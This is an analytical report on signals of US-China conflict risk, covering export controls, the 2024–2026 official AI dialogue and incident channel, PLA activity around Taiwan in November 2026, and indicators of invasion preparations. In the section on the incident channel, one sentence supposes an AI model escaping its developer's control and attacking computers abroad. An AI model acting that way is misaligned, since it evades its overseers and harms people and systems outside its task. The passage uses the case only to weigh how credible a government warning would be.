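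The warning time before Pearl Harbor was 23 months if counted from the end of the US-Japan commercial treaty, or a little over four months if counted from the asset freeze. Four months was long enough for diplomacy, and the two governments used it to negotiate. The chip controls of October 2022 have been in place for more than four years without a war, so anyone who took them as a warning of imminent war was wrong.

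Governments can easily bluff with export controls. The 100% tariff Trump announced in October 2025 never took effect, and a draft list like China's isn't binding. Governments can also tighten controls without announcing it, by delaying licences or writing privately to a supplier. In 1941 US officials stopped oil exports to Japan by turning down applications, and President Roosevelt took weeks to notice. Records of licences granted and goods shipped are therefore better evidence than the rules, though they are harder to get.

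## Official AI talks: from Geneva in 2024 to the 2026 incident channel

By early December 2026, the American and Chinese governments were known to have held only two official sessions on AI, 28 months apart. Official talks are those between governments, not among scholars or retired officials. People often find such talks reassuring, in contrast to export controls, because they suggest that the two governments are managing their rivalry. They take a walkout as a sign that trouble may be coming.

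### A meeting in Geneva and a sentence in Lima

President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start AI talks when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Technology officials from the White House and the State Department led the American side, and a foreign ministry diplomat responsible for North America led the Chinese side. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and each government issued its own summary. In August 2024, Chinese officials said a second round would follow at a suitable time, but it had not taken place by the time Biden left office in January 2025.

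The most specific commitment came at a leaders' meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In the Brookings essay collection *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?*, David Edelman writes that around 2020 serious defence officials in both capitals suspected the other side of putting AI on or near the nuclear button. Experts outside government kept discussing the issue while formal contact was "non-existent", and quiet diplomacy later turned their work into the Lima statement. Counting only official meetings would have missed most of this process.

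Patricia Kim, in the same collection, calls the sentence a pledge to exclude AI from nuclear command and control. That goes further than the wording, because a government could keep the promise and still use AI to detect incoming missiles or advise the person who decides whether to use nuclear weapons. Kim also thinks implementation and verification matter far more than rhetoric, and the leaders arranged for neither.

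After Trump returned to office in January 2025, the two governments spent the year on tariffs, chips and rare earths. The AI talks lapsed without any announcement.

### From Beijing to Washington, May to September 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days later a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed that he and Xi had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The leaders also endorsed a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu (2026) compared the two governments' accounts, in which Washington emphasized deals and Beijing a doctrine, and concluded that they meant different things by stability.

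By July, officials had released few details of the AI talks (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Meanwhile, concern had grown in both countries because Mythos, a model the American company Anthropic released in April, showed an unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks.

The first session took place during trade talks in New York and Washington between 20 and 23 September. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it, according to a Chinese commerce ministry briefing in Wallstreetcn's *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果* (2026). The session was probably short. Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* reports that a person close to the Chinese negotiators told Yuyuan Tantian, a Chinese commentary account, that time had been very tight and that the two sides would discuss specific problems in November.

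At the end of Xi's subsequent state visit to Washington, each government published its own version of what they had agreed on AI. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
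| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The White House announced that both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese version, published a day later, uses "AI" throughout. The difference is minor, but it shows the risk of relying on one government's account of a joint decision.

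The dates also differ. Read strictly, "by November" sets a deadline, while "in November" means during the month. The commerce ministry said at its briefing that it would be before the end of November. A fair test of whether it happened on time would use 30 November, the latest date that fits any of the three versions.

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that neither government had defined which incidents were serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that American officials had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. Under that proposal, each government would still decide whether its own accident qualified.

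The White House also set limits on dialogue. Michael Kratsios, its director of science and technology policy, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. Trump said during the summit he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead.

ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, although the Chinese statement gave little detail. This less noticed part of the agreement may bear more directly on the risk of war.

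### Shenzhen and the exchange due in November

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said that Trump's next meeting with Xi would advance the AI dialogue, which was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

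Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. It was their third meeting of the year, and the accounts of what they agreed on AI vary:

- BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a news summary, reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails". Trump said the leaders had discussed superintelligence, but he did not define it.
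- Bessent told CNBC the next day that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same sentence he said AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).
- China's account was that the two countries should keep AI under human control at all times, according to a headline linked from Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026).

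Bessent's two descriptions differ greatly in scope. A rule about "any" decision would cover a ship's automatic defence against a missile, where a human may have only seconds to react, while a rule about "major" actions might cover only the start of a campaign. The Chinese phrase also covers civilian AI and does not single out the armed forces. Voice of America reported that the military agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. The promise made in Shenzhen was broader than the one made in Lima, but weaker because the governments never published shared wording.

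The promised November exchange probably did not take place, or at least not in a form that either government announced. On 8 October the Chinese foreign ministry declined to say when the meeting would be or whether senior officials would attend. Caixin's article, published five days after the Shenzhen summit, still described the next dialogue as set for November. By 5 December neither government appeared to have named a date, a delegation or a result. An American official could argue that the leaders' own conversation in Shenzhen counted, since it covered AI and Bessent had travelled with Trump, but there is no public sign of a second session led by He and Bessent. Their next obvious opportunity is in mid-December, when Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami.

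There is also no evidence yet that the incident channel works. Bessent's remarks in November gave no start date or procedure for handling alerts, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that on 17 November the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, which was running by 30 August 1963, ten weeks after the two governments signed their agreement on 20 June. Washington and Beijing had announced no such opening ten weeks after the September summit, though the comparison is a little unfair because the 1963 negotiators had already settled the cable routes and equipment when they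 signed.

### When Beijing cuts off talks

China has not suspended AI talks, but it has suspended others, and two recent cases show how such breaks tend to go.

Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan on 2 and 3 August 2022. On 5 August Beijing cancelled three kinds of military talks and suspended cooperation on climate, drugs, cross-border crime, legal assistance and the return of illegal migrants. In July 2024 Beijing halted talks on arms control and nuclear proliferation, blaming American arms sales to Taiwan.

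| Talks | Beijing cut them | They resumed | Break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | August 2022 | November 2022 | 3 months |
| Defence policy | August 2022 | January 2024 | 17 months |
| Drugs | August 2022 | January 2024 | 17 months |
| Safety at sea | August 2022 | April 2024 | 20 months |
| Regional military commanders | August 2022 | September 2024 | 25 months |
| Arms control | July 2024 | Not before Biden left office | At least 6 months |

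Climate talks resumed after Biden and Xi met in Bali. Military talks took longer, partly because of new disputes. In February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, and China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. His successor, Li Shangfu, was under American sanctions, and Beijing turned down a meeting that June. In November 2023 the two leaders agreed to reopen military contacts. Ships and aircraft had close encounters during the break, but there was no fighting.

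The 2024 suspension had even less effect. The two governments had held only one round of arms-control talks, in November 2023, so Beijing gave up little by stopping them. Four months after the suspension, Xi agreed to the sentence on human control of nuclear weapons, which showed that Beijing was still willing to discuss nuclear risk.

In both cases Beijing was punishing Washington over Taiwan, and it broke off talks that Washington wanted more than Beijing did. Trade negotiations continued. A break would be more alarming if a government gave up a channel it valued.

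The AI dialogue is hard to place on that scale because it is part of the trade talks. This gives Beijing a reason to protect it, since the same officials handle tariffs. But the trade truce now runs only to 10 January 2027, and if it collapsed, the AI talks could stop too, even without a dispute over AI. Beijing could also drop AI from the agenda and keep talking about tariffs.

### Better measures than "talks continue"

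Several measures can show more than a yes-or-no record of whether the governments are talking, which would count a handshake the same as a week of technical work. On these measures, the record of the AI talks so far is mixed.

| Measure | Geneva, May 2024 | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank of those leading | Below minister | Vice-premier and Treasury secretary | Presidents; no separate session announced |
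| Expertise | US technology officials, Chinese diplomat in the lead | Economic officials in the lead | Unknown |
| Written result | Separate summaries | Similar texts on a dialogue and a channel | No shared text on military AI |
| Use in an incident | No channel | Channel agreed | No known use |

The delegates' rank rose sharply between 2024 and 2026, which helps if a decision needs authority, but their expertise did not clearly rise with it. Bessent and He can settle a tariff dispute, but neither commands troops or tests AI models. A better sign than high rank would be a delegation that included people from AI testing bodies and the armed forces, with the same people returning for the next meeting.

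It is easy to check whether promised talks happen on time. Since 2023 the US and Chinese governments have promised four rounds of AI talks, two under Biden and two under Trump. They held the first round under each president. The second under Biden never happened, and there is no public sign of the second under Trump. Two out of four is a poor record, although a delay of a few weeks around a crowded summit calendar would mean little by itself.

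Written results deserve more weight when both governments publish the same words and an outsider could use them to detect a breach. Both governments published the same Lima sentence, but an outsider could not use it to detect a breach. A list of reportable incidents with a deadline for reporting them would meet both conditions. Yuyuan Tantian named such a list as a topic for November, along with shared grades of AI risk and some consequence for a government that fails to report.

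The most informative of these measures would be whether either government used the channel in a real incident. If an American model escaped its developer's control and began attacking computers in China, Washington could warn Beijing only by admitting a failure and revealing something about what the model could do. That would make the warning a credible sign of good faith. But a channel may also go unanswered in a crisis. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, American diplomats spent hours unable to get Chinese officials to take their calls. If neither government used the AI channel, it could mean that nothing had gone wrong or that somebody was hiding an incident. Regular test messages would at least show whether somebody answers.

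The remaining measure is whether talks survive a crisis, and how many months pass before the next meeting. It is the most direct measure of whether the rivalry can recover from a shock. The dialogue has had one mild test, when the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on remote access to chips three days before the Shenzhen summit and Xi met Trump anyway. A large arms sale to Taiwan would be a harder test.

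### What the talks are worth

Jeannette Chu, a former American export-control official in Beijing, values the talks mainly for information. Chow reports her argument that they show Washington where Chinese AI is going, what has failed and where it is vulnerable. That is a good reason for American officials to attend, but it offers outsiders little reassurance, because a government preparing for a fight would want the same information.

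Edelman's argument bears more directly on war. If each government wrongly believes the other is about to hand its nuclear weapons to a machine, talks can correct the mistake before either acts on it. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) also argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, sees the working-level and military contacts as an attempt to make stability outlast the two leaders' personal diplomacy, according to ABC News. All three arguments depend on officials continuing to meet when relations are bad, which is when Beijing has usually stopped the meetings.

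The sceptics' complaints differ by country. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), an American conservative assessment of the Beijing summit, concluded that strategic competition had not changed and that future meetings would limit risks without resolving core conflicts. A managed rivalry, however, requires only limits on risk. Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin, calls the September agreement a good first step but objects that an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong. He wants the governments to discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

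Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators said Washington asked for AI talks because it feared China was pulling ahead, and that it would tighten its controls anyway. American critics worry instead that talks will restrain Washington. In 2023 Mike Gallagher, then chairman of the House committee on competition with China, complained that the Biden administration was putting off tough measures to keep meetings going, which he called "zombie engagement".

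Each government's actions during the talks help test these suspicions. The United States did not postpone its remote-access rule until after Shenzhen, though that rule would have been an obvious one to postpone if talks were delaying American controls. China published its draft controls on AI technology three weeks after Xi's visit to Washington. The talks do not seem to have restrained either government much, which is evidence against the charge of delay and for the charge that the talks have little substance. The Chinese commentators were right that more controls would come, but that does not show why Washington wanted to talk.

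### How far to trust a suspension

Some wars have followed a break in talks, but a good share have not. Japan broke off negotiations and diplomatic relations with Russia on 6 February 1904 and attacked two days later. Austria-Hungary broke off relations with Serbia on 25 July 1914 and declared war on 28 July. But Japan was still negotiating with the United States when it attacked in 1941. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet, and the United States joined the bombing nine days after it began.

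Suspended talks are often a false alarm. Beijing suspended official talks with Washington in 1995, 1999, 2008, 2010, 2022 and 2024, usually over Taiwan, and no war followed. The Soviet Union walked out of missile talks in November 1983 but was negotiating again by March 1985. Beijing's six suspensions in the 31 years from 1995 to 2025 give a false-alarm rate of about 19% a year. Even if every war followed a suspension, the likelihood ratio would be at most about 5, so a suspension would raise a yearly war risk of 1.3% to about 6%. If only half of wars did, the ratio would be about 2.6 and the risk would rise to about 3%. In that case, a year without a suspension would lower the risk only to about 0.8%, so continued talks offer little reassurance.

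Where the sign worked, it gave only two days' warning in 1904 and three in 1914. In 2022 the suspension came a day after the military exercises around Taiwan began, so it gave no warning even of those. A slow decline in the rank of the officials attending, the punctuality of meetings and the written results might give months of notice, but the record of those measures is too short to tell.

A government can easily fake interest in talks by sending a delegation while it prepares to attack. It can also easily suspend talks as a bluff, because a suspension does it little harm and can be reversed at the next summit. Outsiders can also think all contact has ended when only public contact has. In May 2023, when most of the military channels were still closed, Biden's national security adviser met China's top diplomat in Vienna over two days, and the governments announced the meeting only after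 it ended.

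## Military activity around Taiwan: the unannounced deployment of November 2026

Military activity around Taiwan bears more directly on war than export controls or talks do, and there is far more data on it. Taiwan's defence ministry publishes a daily count of Chinese aircraft and ships. In November 2026 it recorded the highest monthly total of flights of the year, but well below that of November 2025. Taiwanese officials also reported one of the largest Chinese fleets ever seen in the region, but the ministry's count of warships barely changed.

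### What the ministry counts

Each report covers 24 hours from 6 a.m. It gives the number of sorties, or single flights by aircraft, flown by the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, and then the number that entered Taiwan's air defence identification zone (ADIZ). Taiwan asks aircraft in this zone to identify themselves. These entries don't violate Taiwan's territory, because the zone lies beyond Taiwan's own airspace and extends far over international waters. Some of the aircraft also cross the median line, an informal line down the middle of the Taiwan Strait that both air forces used to respect most of the time.

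The ministry counts warships separately from "official ships", which are mostly coast guard cutters and research vessels. Monthly totals are the sum of the daily counts, so a destroyer that stays for ten days adds ten to the total.

Readers can easily confuse sorties with ADIZ entries. There were 294 sorties in November 2026 but only 202 ADIZ entries, so someone who compared one month's sorties with the next month's entries could find a fall of nearly a third even if activity had not changed.

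The ministry also announces joint combat readiness patrols, in which a group of aircraft operates together with warships. The patrol of 4 November involved 14 aircraft, including fighters, early-warning planes, tankers and drones, and 12 of them crossed the median line. In *Strait Snapshot, October 2026 Update*, part of a monthly series from a George Mason University research project, Connell (2026) treats the frequency of patrols as a better guide to Chinese intentions than total sorties. That is plausible, but the label comes from Taiwan. The ministry's daily releases for late June 2026 did not use it, so that month's count of one patrol may be too low.

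A named exercise is larger and more public. The PLA announces it and usually publishes a map of the areas involved. The PLA's Eastern Theatre Command, which is responsible for Taiwan, released a coordinated series of posters when it launched Justice Mission 2025 in December 2025, as Walberg describes in *Justice Mission–2025*.

### Measures that disagreed

The PLA announced no named exercise in November 2026. The ministry's figures, as compiled by Connell (2026), in *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update*, compare with the previous month like this:

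| Measure | October 2026 | November 2026 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorties | 232 | 294 | Highest of 2026, 27% below November 2025 |
| ADIZ entries | 159 | 202 | Second to May's 216 |
| Median-line crossings | 137 | 137 | No change |
| Joint combat readiness patrols | 5 | 4 | October had the most of any month in 2026 |
| Warships per day | 6.4 | 7.7 | Highest of 2026, almost level with August |
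| Official ships, monthly total | 165 | 79 | Down by half |
| Incursions by government vessels | 12 | 6 | Down by half |

The first four days of November had 111 sorties, or 38% of the month's total. The busiest day of the year was 2 November, with 49 aircraft. The ministry announced no patrol that day and did not describe any of the aircraft as crossing the median line, so an analyst who tracked only patrols or crossings would have missed the peak.

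The ship counts differed even more. Officials in Taipei said China had more than 100 navy and coast guard vessels at sea across the region in early November. The ministry's daily count of warships around Taiwan never exceeded 12 that month, and it reached 12 only on 22 November, after the larger fleet had begun to shrink. Most of the fleet was probably too far from the island to appear in the daily count.

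Even the larger number caused confusion. Joseph Wu, secretary-general of Taiwan's National Security Council, posted the figure of more than 100 ships on 3 November. Ten days later, anonymous officials told Reuters there were about 70. Reuters reported the change as a reduction in the deployment, and the 70 included only ships inside the first island chain, the line of islands running from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines and Indonesia. China.com's *台海大规模海上集结，超百艘舰艇参演* (2026), a Chinese commentary, still complained that nobody had explained the missing thirty ships.

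### "Silent intimidation" or several operations at once

The alarming interpretation comes mainly from an unnamed senior Taiwanese security official quoted in *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in 'silent intimidation' of Taiwan, officials say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. The official said the fleet was larger than the one in Justice Mission and had practised attacks on other armed forces and on cities, including Taiwan's. Ships came from three of the PLA's regional commands. The official inferred that China was rehearsing a blockade of Taiwan and wider operations in the Pacific. During the drills, a Chinese submarine also launched an intercontinental missile from the Yellow Sea into the Chinese mainland.

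On this view, Beijing kept quiet on purpose. The official compared China to a bank robber who points a gun from inside a coat pocket, so that the teller hands over the money but nobody sets off the alarm. A foreign intelligence source also told Reuters that the silence looked deliberate, because it let Beijing apply pressure without a diplomatic backlash before the Shenzhen summit.

Yang (2026) concluded that the surge of October and November was probably several overlapping operations rather than a single coordinated exercise. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published the analysis as *What China's Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn't*.

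The movements of the aircraft carrier *Liaoning* give this some support. Morris, M'Ba and Ho (2026), in *PLA Watch #27*, traced its group past the Japanese island of Miyako on 14 October, into the South China Sea the next day and through the southern Philippines later that month. By 4 November it was northeast of Luzon, the main Philippine island. The carrier had been at sea for three weeks when the fleet reached its peak. The deployment was also partly announced, since the Chinese navy said on 14 October that the group was in the western Pacific for "routine training". But Morris and colleagues describe the whole deployment as one of the PLA's largest exercises in the region.

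The time of year also supports Yang's explanation. The same foreign intelligence source said China normally holds drills late in the year, when the weather is calmer. Taiwan reported about 90 Chinese ships in the region in December 2024 and more than 100 in early December 2025. Neither deployment had a name or led to fighting.

Evidence that ships from the three commands trained together under one commander would decide between the two interpretations. The Taiwanese official described the three commands' forces as coordinated, which is a weaker claim, and gave no public proof. Taiwan's government also has an interest in foreign governments taking the threat seriously, and Beijing may have welcomed the alarm whichever interpretation is right. If the ships did train under one commander, the PLA was practising something close to what a blockade would require. The total of 100 ships means much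 less if the commands were simply at sea at the same time.

### The series since 2022

Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking China’s Increased Military Activities in the Indo-Pacific in 2025*, date the last big change to May 2024, when Lai Ching-te became Taiwan's president. Adding the figures for 2026 to theirs gives three periods:

| Period | ADIZ entries per month | Warships per day |
|---|---|---|
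| January 2022 to April 2024 | about 139 | about 5 (from August 2022) |
| May 2024 to December 2025 | 319 | about 7 |
| January to November 2026 | about 165 | about 7 |

Flights into the zone have fallen by almost half since 2025 and are now nearer to the level before Lai took office, but the number of warships has not fallen. An observer who followed only aircraft would therefore think that pressure on Taiwan had eased.

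China's coast guard has become more active, and since June 2026 it has kept up patrols in the open Pacific east of Taiwan, where supplies from American bases would arrive in a war. Connell counted 72 incursions by Chinese government vessels between January and November, and warns against reading the drop in Chinese military flights as a general easing.

The two named exercises of 2025 came in the busy middle period. During Strait Thunder-2025A, Taiwan counted 135 sorties and 38 naval vessels over two days in April, and Chinese ground forces fired rockets at mock targets, including a copy of a Taiwanese gas terminal. Justice Mission, on 29 and 30 December, simulated a blockade. The PLA marked out five large zones around Taiwan's main ports, some reaching well inside its territorial waters, and the exercise affected 857 international flights. Taiwan counted 130 aircraft on the first day, fewer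 than the 153 it counted during an exercise on 14 October 2024. The PLA also refrained from firing ballistic missiles over the island, which it had done in August 2022, and kept its aircraft carriers away.

### How routine activity hides a change

Frequent activity makes the counts less useful as a warning. In early 2024, when the monthly average was about 139 ADIZ entries and the January count was only 64, an analyst might reasonably have decided to raise the alarm whenever entries passed 200 in a month. Every month from May 2024 to December 2025 had at least 209 entries, so the analyst would have raised the alarm for 20 months in a row without a war.

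A higher baseline causes false alarms at first. The analyst could then raise the threshold to 400, but a force that would have caused a shock in 2023 would now pass as normal, so real preparations for an attack may go unnoticed. Ships that are always near Taiwan also need less time to get into position, which may shorten the warning.

Beijing may want to make more kinds of operation routine. CNA's *‘Extraordinary confluence’* (2026) reported analysts' view that joint air patrols with Russia, coast guard activity east of Taiwan and a rare missile test in the Pacific were part of a push to do so, even if nobody had coordinated them.

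### Weather, holidays and summits

Much of the month-to-month change in activity has ordinary causes. When Typhoon Bavi crossed the strait in July 2026, Taiwan saw 11 aircraft in six days, and the warship count dropped to one. It saw no aircraft for four days in October as Typhoon Champi approached, and none for three days during China's National Day holiday. Flights almost stopped for 13 days around the annual meeting of China's legislature in March. Some people attributed that lull to the removal of senior generals or a fuel shortage, but Connell found these explanations less convincing because Chinese forces stayed active in the East and South China Seas. The Daily Signal's *What to Expect in PLA Activities Near Taiwan* had forecast that the Lunar New Year and a planned visit by Trump would affect activity that spring.

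Summits also reduce PLA flights around Taiwan. Taiwan detected no aircraft on 14 and 15 May, while Trump and Xi met in Beijing, and only 15 in the five days around Xi's visit to Washington in September. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, from 14 to 20 November, it detected an average of four a day. Each lull was short, with the PLA holding patrols four days after the Beijing summit, five days after Xi left Washington and two days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

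Three lulls in one year are unlikely to be a coincidence. They suggest that Beijing values the summits enough to avoid an incident during them, which is mild evidence of a managed rivalry. They are weak evidence about its longer-term plans, because a government can easily pause flights for a week. Warships stayed near Taiwan throughout the May summit.

Taiwanese politics also affects PLA activity, though less predictably. The PLA held an exercise after Lai's National Day speech in October 2024, but not after his 2025 and 2026 speeches. The only day in November 2026 without PLA aircraft was the 28th, when Taiwan held local elections. *China & Taiwan Update, December 1, 2026* (Ha, 2026) reports that Lai's party, which Beijing dislikes, made large gains. Beijing may have kept its aircraft away to avoid helping the party further, but a single day is weak evidence.

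### Do exercises lead to war?

Most statistical research on military exercises covers joint ones, in which two or more countries train together. In *Deterrence and Restraint* (2022), Raymond Kuo and Brian Blankenship studied pairs of states from 1973 to 2003. They found that joint exercises between countries without a formal alliance made the partner more likely to escalate disputes, probably because it felt bolder. Exercises between allies had no such effect, which they attribute to the limits alliance treaties place on members.

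Other researchers have asked whether exercises provoke the country they are aimed at. Vito D'Orazio's *War Games* (2012) compared the dates of American and South Korean exercises with North Korea's behaviour and found no systematic escalation in response. Victor Cha and colleagues at CSIS reached a similar result in 2016, finding that the state of diplomacy before an exercise predicted North Korea's behaviour better than the exercise itself did.

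These results are only partly relevant to Taiwan. The PLA's exercises around the island usually involve no partner that could become bolder. The researchers also asked whether exercises cause conflict, while someone looking for a warning needs to know whether a country that plans to attack is likely to hold an exercise first. Historical cases are more useful for that question, but there are only a handful.

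In the best-known case of an exercise used as cover for an attack, Egypt began what it presented as a regular exercise beside the Suez Canal on 1 October 1973. On 6 October its troops crossed the canal and attacked Israeli positions. Egypt had called up reservists and sent them home about twenty times that year. Israel had partly mobilised in the spring, at considerable expense, against an attack that did not come. In October Israeli military intelligence again saw large forces at the canal, but its analysts had seen so many exercises that they dismissed the build-up and judged until almost the last day that war was unlikely.

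A better sign was available on the night of 4 October, when the Soviet Union began flying the families of its advisers out of Egypt and Syria. It had not done this during the earlier exercises.

Other governments have used exercises as cover. Warsaw Pact armies trained in Czechoslovakia in the summer of 1968 and invaded it that August. Russian troops finished an exercise near Georgia on 2 August 2008, and some were still nearby when war began less than a week later. Russia held an exercise in Belarus just before it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

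Most military exercises have ended with the troops going home. NATO practised the defence of West Germany for decades, and American and South Korean forces held some of the largest exercises in the world almost every year from 1976 to 1993. But sometimes the exercise itself creates the danger. In the winter of 1986–87 India moved several hundred thousand soldiers towards Pakistan for an exercise called Brasstacks. Pakistan feared an invasion and moved its own forces forward, and the two governments had to negotiate a withdrawal.

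By this standard, a large announced exercise such as Justice Mission is not very similar to Egypt's. Its apparent purpose was to punish Taiwan and deter Washington. A government that wanted surprise would do better with repeated, unannounced activity that observers had come to expect, as in November 2026. That deployment would be much more worrying if China had also been mobilising reserves and stockpiling supplies.

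### Exercises, AI and chips

No large exercise around Taiwan appears to have been a response to AI or chip controls. Each followed a political event that concerned Taiwan directly:

| Exercise | Event before it |
|---|---|
| August 2022 (no formal name) | Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taipei |
| Joint Sword, April 2023 | President Tsai Ing-wen's meeting with the US House Speaker |
| Joint Sword-2024A, May 2024 | Lai's inauguration |
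| Joint Sword-2024B, October 2024 | Lai's National Day speech |
| Strait Thunder-2025A, April 2025 | Lai calling China a "foreign hostile force" |
| Justice Mission 2025, December 2025 | A record $11.1 billion US arms sale to Taiwan |

The timing of the chip controls fits this pattern. China held no large exercise around Taiwan in the weeks after the American packages of October 2022 and October 2023. The December 2024 package came about a week before the fleet of 90 ships appeared, but Lai had also just returned from a Pacific tour with stops in Hawaii and Guam, and that trip is the more likely trigger. In November 2026 the United States tightened its rules on remote access to chips in the middle of the week with the fewest Chinese military flights that month.

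A real blockade of Taiwan like the one Justice Mission simulated could cut off much of the world's supply of advanced AI chips. Beijing would have to consider that consequence, but it is not evidence that chips are the reason for the exercises.

### How much warning an exercise gives

Military exercises, or troop movements presented as exercises, came before the attacks of 1968, 1973, 2008 and 2022, but nobody has a complete list of wars that would show how often this happens. They may be more common before a land invasion, since large ground forces are hard to move without an explanation.

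The false-alarm rate around Taiwan is easier to work out. The six large exercises in the table fell in six of the 52 months from August 2022 to November 2026, or about 12%. Even if every attack came within a month of such an exercise, the likelihood ratio would be at most about 9. The yearly war risk of 1.3% from RAND's list of rivalries is about 0.1% a month, so an exercise would raise the risk for that month to about 1% at most. China held at least one of these exercises in four of the five years from 2022 to 2026, so counting by year limits the ratio to 1.25 and makes the exercises look almost useless as a warning sign. A new monthly high in sorties probably has a ratio close to 1 on its own, because the number depends so much on weather and the political calendar.

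When an exercise hid an attack, the warning was usually short. Egypt's 1973 exercise began five days before its war with Israel, and Russia's 2008 exercise ended five days before its war with Georgia. The Warsaw Pact's 1968 exercise gave about two months' warning, but Czechoslovakia's leaders could not tell whether Moscow was preparing an invasion or only threatening one. Around Taiwan, the PLA has usually announced its exercises on the day they began.

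Exercises are also a good way to deceive. They use real ships and aircraft, so they look like an expensive way to signal a threat, but armed forces need training anyway, so the threat adds little expense. A government can hold an exercise as a bluff, or hold so many that nobody reacts to the last one. Outsiders can also misread the reported numbers of ships and aircraft, which depend on what Taiwan detects and chooses to publish. Ships can also make themselves harder to track. On 20 October 2026, a Chinese cutter entered restricted waters around Dongsha, a remote island that Taiwan holds, with its tracking transponder switched off.

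## Preparations for war: the invasion checklist and the test of Ukraine in 2021–22

In 2022 senior American officers were warning that Xi Jinping had told his forces to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, and some people in US intelligence reportedly thought an attack could come as soon as 2024. In response, Culver (2022) listed what China would have to do first in *How We Would Know When China Is Preparing to Invade Taiwan*. He had worked on East Asia during 35 years at the CIA before retiring in 2020. Many of the steps on his list are wasteful or harmful unless a war is coming, unlike the patrols and exercises that armed forces carry out in peacetime.

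### From missile production to blood drives

| Time before an invasion | What China would do |
|---|---|
| A year or more | Raise production of missiles and long-range rockets |
| 6 to 12 months | Stop releasing soldiers whose service is ending |
| 3 to 6 months | Halt most regular training and overhaul almost all major equipment |
| At least 3 to 4 months | Order national mobilisation |
| No lead time given | Set up field hospitals near ports and airfields, hold blood drives, hide command posts, lay fuel pipelines to civilian ports, cancel leave |

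Munitions come first because a modern war uses them up quickly and factories need time to replace them. The training halt lets crews repair ships and aircraft before a war. Culver also expects the navy to use the halt to replace the batteries in its non-nuclear submarines and to practise loading missiles and torpedoes.

National mobilisation is the most public step, and China has not taken it since 1979, when it invaded Vietnam. Local committees would take over ferries, cargo ships, aircraft, trains and trucks, and call up reservists to guard infrastructure and repair bomb damage. According to a leaked recording of an exercise in April 2022, the southern province of Guangdong alone planned to mobilise hundreds of thousands of people, almost 1,000 ships and 20 airports.

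Culver takes his financial signs from CSIS's *Economic Indicators of Chinese Military Action against Taiwan*, by Gerard DiPippo. In the last weeks or months before a war, Beijing might tighten limits on moving money abroad, freeze foreigners' financial assets in China and sell its own assets overseas. It might also ration oil and gas, suspend exports of food or critical minerals, stock up quickly on medicine and stop important people from travelling.

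DiPippo separates these abrupt measures from slower ones, such as making more technology at home and stockpiling commodities. He calls the slower ones "indeterminate" because Beijing would want them even if it only meant to withstand or deter foreign sanctions.

### Why Culver expects to see an invasion coming

Most of these preparations harm the country that makes them. An armed force that stops training gets worse at fighting, and a country that hands its ferries and trucks to the army loses trade. Few governments would accept that damage for a bluff. Blood drives do little harm, but donated red blood cells keep for only about six weeks in a refrigerator, so a large collection near the coast suggests that planners expect casualties soon.

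The preparations would also involve too many people to stay secret. Culver thinks surprise would be "a casualty of the sheer scale of the undertaking". He describes an invasion of Taiwan as the largest and farthest amphibious operation in modern history, and thinks Chinese planners would have to assume that the United States would fight, so they would prepare the whole country for a war that might last years.

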